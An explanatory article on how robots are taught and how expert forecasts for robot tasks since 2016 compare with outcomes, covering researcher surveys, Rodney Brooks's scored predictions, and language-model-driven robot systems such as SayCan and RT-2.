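# Forecasts and Outcomes in Robotics: Why Some Robot Tasks Advanced Faster Than Expected After Large Language Models and Others Did Not

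## How robots are taught, and what a dated forecast claims

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. The field began in the 1950s, and for most of its history the robots in practical use were factory arms that repeated fixed motions in spaces engineers had arranged for them. Robots that can handle streets, kitchens and crowds have taken much longer to develop, and people have been predicting when they will arrive for decades. Since 2016, AI researchers, executives and professional forecasters have predicted dates for dozens of robot tasks, from folding laundry to running a road race. Some of those tasks were achieved earlier than predicted, and others are overdue. Understanding that record requires knowing roughly how robots come to do tasks and more precisely what a dated forecast claims.

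### From sensing to movement

According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), a robot needs sensors, such as cameras, to take readings; actuators, meaning motors and grippers, to produce movement; and a control system to choose the movement based on the readings. Researchers usually call the program that chooses the movement a policy, and today it is often a neural network.

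The policy runs in a loop in which the robot moves, the movement changes its sensor readings, and the policy chooses again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, call this see-think-act and use a small drone as their example. Its software checks about 30 camera frames a second for objects but updates its 3D map of the surroundings only about twice a second. A planner revises the flight path ten times a second, and the controller that keeps the drone on that path acts around 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may take 1,000 readings a second. The map can lag because walls don't move, but the controller has to be fast because a gust of wind tips the drone at once. Unlike a chatbot, which can pause before answering with little consequence, a robot may fall over if it pauses.

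Locomotion is moving the robot's own body, by walking, running or rolling. Manipulation is moving or changing something else with hands, grippers or tools. *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) adds the term mobile manipulation for tasks that require both, such as carrying a plate to the sink. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler for a robot than most jobs because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when a hand closes on them, and the policy has to cope with whichever it meets.

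### Three ways to get a policy

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. For most of the field's history an engineer would have written the policy by hand, starting from trigonometry. If the arm has two links of equal length l, and its joints stand at angles θ1 and θ2, the hand is at

x = l cos θ1 + l cos(θ1 + θ2), y = l sin θ1 + l sin(θ1 + θ2).

The program solves this problem in reverse. Given the position of the cup, it searches for joint angles that bring the hand there, and as the arm moves it measures the remaining gap and corrects in proportion. Capuano and colleagues, who go through the two-link case, regard such methods as a valid choice in static, well-controlled places such as a production line. The methods run into trouble when the lighting changes or somebody moves the cup. Touching anything also causes trouble, because friction and soft materials are hard to capture in equations.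 In *Stanford robot learns to grasp everyday chores* (2006), Andrew Ng, who led a home-robot project at Stanford, said that balancing a spinning top on a sword's edge was a solved problem but picking up an unfamiliar cup was not. Ng told Stanford Magazine, in *A Multitasking Machine* (2007), that part of the difficulty is that the robot has never seen the object before, so it can't know what the far side looks like.

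Imitation learning replaces the equations with examples. A person steers the arm remotely (teleoperation) and picks up the cup again and again while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given one of the recorded images, it outputs roughly the movement the person made at that moment. In Capuano and colleagues' sample recording script, the camera runs at 30 frames a second and a demonstration lasts up to a minute, so one attempt yields as many as 1,800 images with matching movements. This method doesn't require anyone to define a good grasp, but it does require many demonstrations. When the startup Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out, its researchers supplied 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, for that single task, according to Understanding AI. A policy trained this way is also likely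 to be narrow, since a cup on a high shelf in a dim room may resemble nothing in the recordings.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a score. The arm tries movements more or less at random. The programmer awards points, perhaps a few for bringing the gripper closer to the cup and many for lifting it, with a penalty for knocking it over, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. In the notation of *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, the aim is the policy with the highest expected value of

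r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

where each r is the points earned at one step and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes late points count for a little less than early ones. Thousands of failed grabs would wreck a real arm, so engineers usually let the policy fail in a simulator first. They also have to get the score right. According to *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), reinforcement learning has become a dominant method for fast, agile locomotion, but tuning a score with many terms by hand can hold it back. Imitation avoids both the score and most of the risky experimenting, which is why much manipulation research relies on it.

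Teams often combine the three. Many now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The robot foundation model that draws most on language models is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements.

### What a year in a forecast means

A forecast that robots will do a task "by 2030" doesn't state how likely that is. Forecasters usually address this by giving a median forecast year, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) estimated such years for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by surveying 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. For each task, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within three years, 50% within eight and 90% within twenty-five.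 The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves of the about 250 people who had considered that task, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%.

A median forecast year of 2030 means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2030 as before, so a task first achieved in 2033 does not prove the forecast wrong. A large set of forecasts is easier to judge. If the median years are well chosen, about half the events should happen before them. A long run of misses in one direction is evidence against the forecasters, but weaker evidence if a single breakthrough could have affected many tasks at once.

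Some surveys use "median" for a different quantity. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), each respondent named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and the overall median, 2040, was the middle answer. The average was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers can make the average much later.

The wording of a question also affects the forecast date. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which an event would reach fixed probabilities, and asked the other half for its probability by fixed years. For when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

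### Four events that share a name

A probability is useful only if readers know which event it refers to. "Robots can clear a table" may mean that a robot has done it in a filmed demonstration, that the task is feasible, that a robot that can do it is on sale, or that such robots are widely used.

A video shows that a robot did a task at least once, under conditions its makers chose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complains in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that viewers rarely learn how many takes a video needed, and that some videos are sped up or have someone off camera steering the robot.

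Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Respondents to the survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead predicted when a milestone would be "achieved and made public". That can happen years after a task becomes feasible if no lab pursues it, so the two surveys' dates for similar tasks are not directly comparable.

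A product has to work for customers without its designers' help. Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it succeeds 99.9% of the time at low cost, and another ten for each additional nine. He bases this on nearly five decades in robotics rather than on measurement, though his companies have sold robots in quantity. Wide use takes even longer. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls contributing to a field that is now central to drones and farm robots but took thirty years to start becoming practical.

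Clearing up after a meal has long been a test case for robots. In 2006 Ng hoped to develop, within a decade, technology that would make it useful to put a robot in every home and office, and gave the example of one that tidies up after a dinner party and loads the dishwasher. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists clips of PR1, a prototype from around 2008, cleaning up a room and unloading a dishwasher. A person was controlling the prototype remotely at that stage, according to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*. When IEEE Spectrum reposted PR1 footage in its *Video Friday* column in 2013, it assumed that much of the movement was teleoperated or pre-programmed.

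Autonomous robots followed soon after. *The Robotic Busboy* (Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, 2008) describes a system of several robots that collected objects and loaded them into a dishwasher rack. It ran in public for several hours among several hundred people. In 2012, according to Brown University, a conference contest set PR2, the successor to PR1, the goal of clearing dishes from a table autonomously. In November 2025 the startup Sunday published video of its home robot, Memo, autonomously moving dinnerware from a table to a dishwasher. Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) reports 68 separate interactions with 21 objects. The company also tried the task in rented homes where it had collected no training data, after giving the robot a 3D map of each.

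So the year in which clearing a table became feasible depends on the setting. For a prepared room and a simple rack, 2008 is defensible. For a stranger's kitchen, the 2025 film is better evidence, but Sunday gave no success rate for the task, and the rate matters a great deal in a job this long. If each of 68 steps worked 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from a slip, it would finish the table about half the time. At 99.9% a step, it would finish about 93% of the time. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) calls demonstrations a poor measure of progress and proposes that developers report how well a skill works, over what range of conditions, and how much extra data or tuning each new home requires. By July 2026, Sunday had reported these for laundry but not for dishes.

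In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Letem světem Applem's *Humanoidní robot NEO vám uklidí byt, otevře dveře* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned start of deliveries. The first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores alone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For unfamiliar tasks, they can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset. These sessions also provide training data. Happy Mag's *This new 20K robot can do your dishes* lists clearing the table among the jobs that need such a session, so customers can order this service before the robot can do it alone. Sunday's robot, Memo, is not yet on sale. Sunday planned to place it with fifty households for testing in late 2026, eWeek's *Meet Memo, the Robot That Does Real Chores* reports. There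 is no date yet for wide use.

A vaguely worded forecast cannot be marked right or wrong when the events are this far apart. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in 2016, Stone, Brooks and colleagues expected new research on robot manipulation to be applicable in the home "perhaps around 2025". If they meant demonstrations in real homes, Sunday's November 2025 film confirms the forecast. If they meant a product that does the chores unaided, 2025 was too early. If they meant a robot in the ordinary household, 2025 was also too early, and nobody can yet say by how much.

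Even carefully worded forecasts are harder to make for the years after 2022, because some robot tasks sped up and others did not. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, language models improved very quickly, and robotics laboratories adopted the same recipe of large networks and as much data as they could collect. They had far less data to work with. The Stanford review compares the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, behind a large language model with roughly a million recorded episodes in the largest robot datasets. The new methods might have been expected to speed up all robot tasks, or the shortage of data to hold them all back.

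## What experts forecast for robots since 2016, and what happened

Robots could do some tasks sooner than forecasters expected but missed the forecast dates for others. The best record of these forecasts is a series of four surveys of AI researchers, from 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023. The organisers asked each new group about many of the same tasks, three times before ChatGPT and once after, so the forecasts can be compared with each other and with what happened. Two other records help to check the survey forecasts. Rodney Brooks has marked his own dated predictions every year since 2018, and in 2013 two Oxford researchers ranked hundreds of occupations by how easily computers could take them over.

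### Four groups of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 people who had published at one of the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015. They were 21% of the 1,634 people contacted in spring 2016. The questionnaire covered 32 narrow tasks, but each person saw only a few, so each task's forecast comes from a small group: 30 people for laundry, 35 for LEGO and 28 for running.

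The 2016 respondents were machine-learning researchers, not specifically roboticists. To address that concern, the survey team cited a separate survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which roboticists gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at everything by 2065, and other AI experts gave the same chance by 2061. The 2016 group said 2057 on a nearly identical question. The similar dates offer some reassurance about the broad question, but they don't show that people who train neural networks can judge how hard it is for a robot to fold a shirt.

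The exact wording of the robot tasks matters, because the short labels hide how different the standards are:

- **Laundry:** fold it as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee.
- **LEGO:** physically assemble any set, given the pieces and the instructions, with robot hardware that isn't specialised for the job.
- **Running:** beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, in a two-legged robot body.

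The laundry robot has to match an ordinary worker, and the running robot has to beat champions. A robot fails the laundry task if it folds neatly but slowly, and the LEGO task if it can build most sets but not all. Respondents also forecast when whole occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, could be automated. The test was whether machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody chose to use them.

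*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey sent to 2,652 authors. Of the 524 who replied, 296 gave usable forecasts. Their forecasts covered 18 of the 2016 tasks and four new ones, with about 36 forecasts per task. The survey team also recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016 and could match old and new answers for 49 people.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 2016 questions almost exactly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, received 738 replies, some of them partial, between June and August 2022, a response rate of 17%. The survey closed a few months before ChatGPT came out. For 2023, Grace and colleagues widened the pool from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, and got 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. They kept all the old tasks, including ones that AI had arguably mastered already, and added new ones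 such as wiring a house. Each task received around 250 forecasts, so the 2023 medians depend much less than the earlier ones on which respondents happened to see each question.

### From three guesses to one median

The smooth curve that the survey teams fitted to each respondent's three year-and-probability pairs is a gamma distribution, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the years pass and has just two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the task has become feasible within t years is

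F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k)·θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three stated points, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. The average of all n curves is then

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the median is the t at which G(t) reaches 0.5.

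Averaging respondents' probability curves can give a different median from averaging their median dates. Suppose two respondents have curves of the simplest shape, k = 1, and one thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within 4 years and the other within 40. Their curves are 1 − 2^(−t/4) and 1 − 2^(−t/40), and the average of the two crosses 50% at about 10.4 years, while the average of their medians is 22. At 10.4 years the first person is 84% sure that the task is feasible and the second only 16% sure, so the published median would match neither person's view.

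The 2019 team fitted the same kind of curve to each respondent's answers, but then took the median k and the median θ across respondents and drew a single curve from those. They preferred this method because a few extreme answers affect it less. The choice can matter a lot. For the 2016 task of outplaying professional game testers on every Atari game, the original averaging method gives a median of 8.8 years, or 2025, while the 2019 method gives late 2033 from the same answers.

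A third method is to take the median answer instead of averaging curves. In Levermore (2023), a scorecard of the 2016 forecasts, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities does this for the respondents who named a year for each probability. The medians are 5.5 years for laundry, 10 for LEGO and 10 for the race, compared with 5.6, 8.4 and 11.8 from the averaged curves. A forecast may therefore miss by a year or two because of the method used to combine the answers.

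### Forecasts against outcomes

The table uses the medians that the 2016 and 2023 teams published, which come from averaged curves. Each forecast year is the survey year plus the median, to the nearest year or so.

| Task | Survey | Median wait | Forecast year | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2016 | 5.6 years | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2016 | 8.4 years | 2024 | Missed its date |
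| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km, on two legs | 2016 | 11.8 years | 2028 | Ahead of its date: robots have outrun the human record for the half-marathon |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2016 | about 11 years | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2016 | about 37 years | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US and Canadian university mathematics contest | 2016 | 33.8 years | 2050 | Reached, more than twenty years early |
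| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 43.4 years | 2059 | AI proves major open problems, decades early |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 17 years | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 27 years | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

Two of the mathematics rows need a qualification. The journal task requires the machine to work autonomously and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, so people can still argue about whether AI has fully met it. The unsolved-problem task asks for a solution "without more input from humans", which is a stricter standard than finding a proof with AI's help. Even with these qualifications, the forecasts were too pessimistic. In 2016 the typical respondent gave only a 10% chance of journal-quality theorems within ten years and a 10% chance of a Putnam win within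 fifteen, according to Levermore's figures.

Whether the race came early depends on the forecast used. It came about two years before the published median, roughly on time by the 2016 respondents' middle answer of ten years, and about six years before the 2022 group's date of 2032. So robot running surprised mainly the experts in the later survey. The 2016 group was also very unsure, giving a 10% chance within five years and a 90% chance only within twenty.

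The 2016 group got the order badly wrong. It expected machines to fold laundry almost 38 years before they could produce publishable mathematics, and to build any LEGO set about 25 years before they could win the Putnam. Machines did the mathematics while the two physical tasks were already overdue. The 2023 group made a milder version of the same mistake, although ChatGPT was by then almost a year old. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that this group expected to take more than ten years. The only physical one is wiring a house, which the group expected ten years before the famous mathematics problem.

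### Dates that moved later

The repeated questions show whether researchers changed their minds as the years went by. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, set the 2016 answers beside those of 2022. Of the 32 tasks, 27 had moved later and five had moved earlier. Laundry slipped five and a half years, from 2021.5 to 2027. The 5 km race slipped six years, from 2026 to 2032, and LEGO only one, from 2026 to 2027. (Alexander's dates match Levermore's middle answers, so they differ a little from those in the table.)

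By these forecasts, the race and laundry were almost no closer in 2022 than in 2016, despite six years of robotics research. The race was ten years away in both surveys, so its expected date slipped by six years. Laundry went from five and a half years away to five. LEGO did get closer, from ten years away to five.

The forecasts that moved earlier were all for tasks in language, code or mathematics. The date for proving theorems publishable in journals moved up by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and writing a bestselling novel by 14. Deciphering an unknown language moved up by four years and writing simple Python programs by one. Part of this shift had appeared by 2019, when *Forecasting AI Progress* found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks, including the Putnam (about 29 years earlier) and the novel (about 25). Its respondents were also more optimistic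 about LEGO. That survey asked when tasks would be publicly achieved, a stricter test than feasibility, so its earlier dates reflect a real change of view. The gap between symbolic and physical tasks had therefore begun to appear in surveys well before ChatGPT made it obvious.

Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The forecast for laundry could not have returned to its original date, which had already passed when the 2023 group answered. That group still gave laundry at least an even chance within ten years. Its forecast for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers' optimism had grown much more for AI in general than for the particular tasks on the list.

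### Marking the forecasters

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts up to February 2023 using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given for each task and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The 2016 group got 0.21. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts so that each task received another task's dates, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the group had some sense of which tasks were hard. The group had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by February 2023, and Levermore counted ten. Progress was faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

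That fairly good mark depends on when Levermore awarded it. His rules score each forecast at the last probability level the group had reached, with a minimum of 10%. By early 2023 laundry stood at 50% and hadn't happened, which gives a penalty of 0.25. LEGO, the race and the Putnam each stood at 10% and hadn't happened either, which gives a penalty of 0.01 each. Now that the Putnam has been won, the same calculation gives that task a penalty of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecaster who puts a hard task far in the future scores well every year until the task is achieved, and the early scorecard was full of such tasks. Levermore expected that another five years of data would give a much better picture.

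The 2022 group's forecasts had done worse by the time Alexander wrote about them in 2023. Nine of the tasks had been achieved, all earlier than the group's median forecast, and eight fell outside its confidence range. Some had been achieved before the survey began. For example, Pluribus beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the group forecast that milestone for 2027. Alexander also reports that ChatGPT achieved five tasks within about three months of the survey's close, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the expected and actual order of the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2. This is weak support for using the surveys to predict which robot task comes next, though the sample of finished tasks was small and included no robot tasks.

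Even deciding whether a task has been achieved involves judgement. In March 2020 the AI company DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts that as achieving the Atari task, while Alexander and Levermore both count the task as unmet. Alexander and Levermore agreed that robots had done none of the three robot tasks as of early 2023.

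### Brooks marks his own predictions

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks recalled wanting to counter hype that had led the public to expect truck-driving jobs, or all manual work, to vanish soon. The predictions cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and they take three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050. He has promised to score them every January until 2050.

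For robots, the 2018 list contains these dates:

- **Dexterous hands that anyone can buy:** no earlier than 2030, and by 2040.
- **A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter:** a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.
- **A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing:** no earlier than 2028.
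- **A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door:** a demonstration no earlier than 2025 and working systems no earlier than 2028.

In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well and had been, if anything, "a little too optimistic". He knew of no demonstration of the parcel delivery. The best he could find for the home robot was indoor navigation by machines that couldn't manage a single step. He had expected more progress on most of these problems in eight years.

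In July 2026, Brooks (2026) settled seven predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* because he saw no way left for events to overturn them. Two of these were the elderly-care robot and the working delivery robot. He wrote that there had been no real visible progress on them in eight of the ten years he had allowed. Nineteen predictions remain open across all three fields, including five marked "not in my lifetime". He thinks his dates for home-robot products, 2030 and 2035, may be too early.

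A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect record today. Brooks's dates are informative because they were bold when he made them. The 2016 survey forecast that robots could fold laundry by 2022 and assemble any LEGO set by 2024, while Brooks didn't expect a capable general-purpose hand on the market before 2030. The comparison isn't exact, since the survey dated laboratory feasibility and Brooks dated a product, but his more cautious forecast about handling objects has done better so far. His predictions that something would happen by a certain date are riskier, and some of them have failed. He expected a conversational agent with real long-term memory to be in use by 2025, but in January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic, because he doesn't accept that current chatbots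 remember in the way he meant.

Brooks also scores his own predictions. Since January 2025 he has used an extra category for events that look like what he predicted but rely on hidden human help. His main example is robotaxis with remote staff. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets him stand by a prediction that a less strict judge might call wrong. He has a commercial interest too, since he often criticizes humanoid robots and his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots.

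Brooks's list contains no athletic feats. He dismisses dancing and somersaulting humanoids as "theater" because engineers train them for exactly the floor and walls in the video. A robot that outruns champions therefore doesn't count against his forecasts, although it would have surprised most of the 2022 survey group. Brooks predicted dates for useful services in other people's homes, and none of those has arrived early.

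In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks explains why he thinks other people's forecasts get dates wrong. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of use at scale. Hype moves far faster than any of these, and forecasters confuse one time scale with another. A reader objected in the comments that the cycles seem to be getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks answered that people had said the same in every one of his examples. Those precedents are a fair argument about hardware, but they don't rule out that a given technology will be an exception. One of his own predictions includes a fast case. In 2018 he predicted that the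 next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work already published. Language models filled that role in 2023, and he freely admits that he had no idea it would be them.

### Ranking jobs instead of dating tasks

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model and official data on what each job requires to estimate the chance of automation for 702 US occupations. Their best-known result was that 47% of US employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They expected work to be harder to automate if it required perceiving and handling objects in messy settings, creative thinking or social skill. The estimated risk fell as pay and education rose, with dishwashers at 77% and mathematicians at about 5%.

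Ten years later a team led by OpenAI researchers ranked occupations by exposure to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needed to do it, with no loss of quality. Higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Mathematicians were among the most exposed and dishwashers among the least.

The reversal doesn't by itself refute Frey and Osborne, because the two rankings measure different things. Theirs assessed whether computer-controlled equipment of any kind, including robots, could replace the worker. The later one covered only language models and measured time saved, which may leave the worker in place. Still, the 2013 ranking rested on a judgement that originality would protect a mathematician's job better than manual skill would protect a dishwasher's. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey made the same judgement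 when they expected machines to fold laundry decades before they could prove theorems.

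## Following a spoken instruction

Language models changed the task of following spoken instructions more directly than any other robot task. The robot has to work out what the person wants and then do it. Working out what the person wants is a language problem, and AI improved at language faster than forecast. Carrying out the instruction usually involves handling objects, a skill at which robots improved more slowly than forecast.

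The researcher surveys give no predicted date to compare with the outcome, because none of the robot tasks they repeated tests whether a robot can follow a request in ordinary words. The LEGO task comes closest, but its instructions are a fixed booklet. In 2022, a Google team connected a language model to a kitchen robot and suggested, without giving a date, that robots would improve as language models did. Experiments since then give some idea of how far that is true.

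### Fixed commands

Until about 2022, robots that took commands in words usually needed short ones that named both the action and the object, such as "pick up the sponge". Planning software could combine actions into a longer task, but engineers had to define the actions and constraints in advance. A request like "I spilled my drink, can you help?" didn't contain a command the robot could look up.

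Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tested such methods on 101 kitchen requests. One method fed the whole request into a policy that had learned short commands by imitation, and it failed every time. Another compared the request with a list of known commands and ran the one closest in meaning. It completed 60% of the requests that needed a single action and none of the others, or 9% overall. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so it may not have tuned them very hard. Still, poor tuning is unlikely to explain why both scored zero on the 86 harder requests.

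### Choosing from a list of skills

The team's own system, SayCan, used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to choose the robot's next action. A language model's output may include actions the robot can't do. For example, a prompt about how a robot would fetch an apple might produce a plan to buy one at a shop. SayCan avoids this by limiting the model to a list of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge".

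Every skill gets two scores. The usefulness score is the probability, according to the language model, that the skill's description would come next in a sensible reply to the request. The feasibility score is the estimated chance that the skill would work at this moment, given what the robot's camera shows. The robot then performs the skill π with the largest value of

p(ℓπ | i) · p(cπ | s, ℓπ),

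where i is the request, ℓπ the skill's description, s the current situation and cπ the event that the skill succeeds. The program adds the chosen skill to the reply and scores the whole list again, until the winner is "done".

For picking things up, the feasibility score comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The network's raw output v was usually between 0.2 and 0.5, so the team rescaled it as (v − 0.2)/0.3 and limited the result to between 0 and 1. Putting something down always scores 1. "Done" always scores 0.1, so the robot chooses it only when nothing else is worth doing.

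The table works through the spilled drink with invented numbers.

| Situation | Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.95 | **0.33** |
| | Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Sponge in front of the robot | Pick up the sponge | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.42** |
| | Bring it to you | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
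| | Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

At first, the language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, but that would close the gripper on empty air. The feasibility score rules it out, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once it has found one, the raw output for picking it up might be 0.38, which rescales to 0.60, and the robot picks it up. In a real kitchen, the robot responded to a similar request by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person.

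The team ran the 101 requests in a mock kitchen, with 15 kinds of object and five locations already on the robot's map. Three people judged each attempt, and at least two had to agree that it had succeeded. SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of the requests and completed 74% of all requests. When the team removed the feasibility score, correct plans fell to 67%. In a real office kitchen, the robot planned almost as well, at 81%, but completed only 60% of the requests. On the longest requests, it planned 73% correctly and completed 47%. It often failed these because the language model stopped early, for instance after the robot had brought one object instead of two.

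To test whether a better language model improved the robot's performance, Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with an older model, FLAN. The share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70%, and the share of completed requests fell from 74% to 61%. They described this as the first time an improvement in language models had led to a similar improvement in robotics, and on that basis predicted that the two fields could advance together.

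The team's other tests suggested a limit to the gains from a better language model. In a comparison of planning alone, without feasibility scores, a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters planned 38% of the requests correctly, a version with 62 billion planned 72%, and the full model planned only 74%. The team also added drawers to the list of skills and tried 21 requests, such as putting a drink away. The robot planned all of them correctly but completed only a third, because it failed to open the drawer far enough or to close it fully, which a better planner could not have fixed.

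The physical skills also took a lot of work to teach. People teleoperated ten robots over 11 months to record 68,000 demonstrations, and the policies learned from these and from 12,000 successful attempts by the robots. The language model, by contrast, learned about kitchens from existing text.

### Writing movements as text

In SayCan, the language model only picks an item from a list, and separate policies carry out the movement without using what the model has learned. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) put both jobs into one network in *RT-2*. They took models that Google had trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and trained them further to answer with robot movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

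The key idea was to write each movement as text. Each step of the robot arm is written as eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, one gives how far to open the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is over. The team divided a fixed range for each quantity except the last into 256 equal slices. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way along one axis in a step, each slice is about 0.4 mm wide, 128 means roughly "stay put", and 192 means about 2.5 cm forward.

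Each training example pairs a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up a can, with eight numbers recorded from a human operator's movement. The team mixed these examples with the original web questions so that the model would keep what it had already learned. When the model is running a robot, the program restricts its output to valid movement numbers, turns them back into motion, takes a new picture and repeats the question. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and could complete this cycle only one to three times a second.

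Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. They compared two versions of RT-2, built on different Google models, with RT-1, an earlier policy trained on the same robot demonstrations but not on web data.

| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the robot training data | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, backgrounds and places | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Requests using ideas absent from the robot data | 17% | 60% | 40% |

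The last row covers requests such as moving a can to the picture of a heart, or moving an apple to the cup of the same colour. The web training made no difference to success on familiar tasks, but it roughly doubled success with unfamiliar things and more than doubled it with unfamiliar ideas.

RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, so size might explain part of the gap. In a separate test, the team trained a network of 5 billion parameters on the robot data alone, and it succeeded in 9% of unfamiliar cases. The same network succeeded in 42% when it started from web training, and in 44% when the robot training also included web data. Since the network's size did not change, the gain came largely from the web data.

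The web data did not teach the robot any new movements, however. RT-2 could pick up, place and push objects in new situations because its demonstrations contained those motions. It did poorly at grasping things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding a towel. In a separate tabletop test, it pushed the correct pen, but the pen rolled off the table.

### Robot models in 2026

Later VLAs are mostly smaller than the largest RT-2, because a robot needs quick answers. π0, the first VLA from Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, compared with estimates in the trillions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The small models are worse at planning long jobs and coping with new settings.

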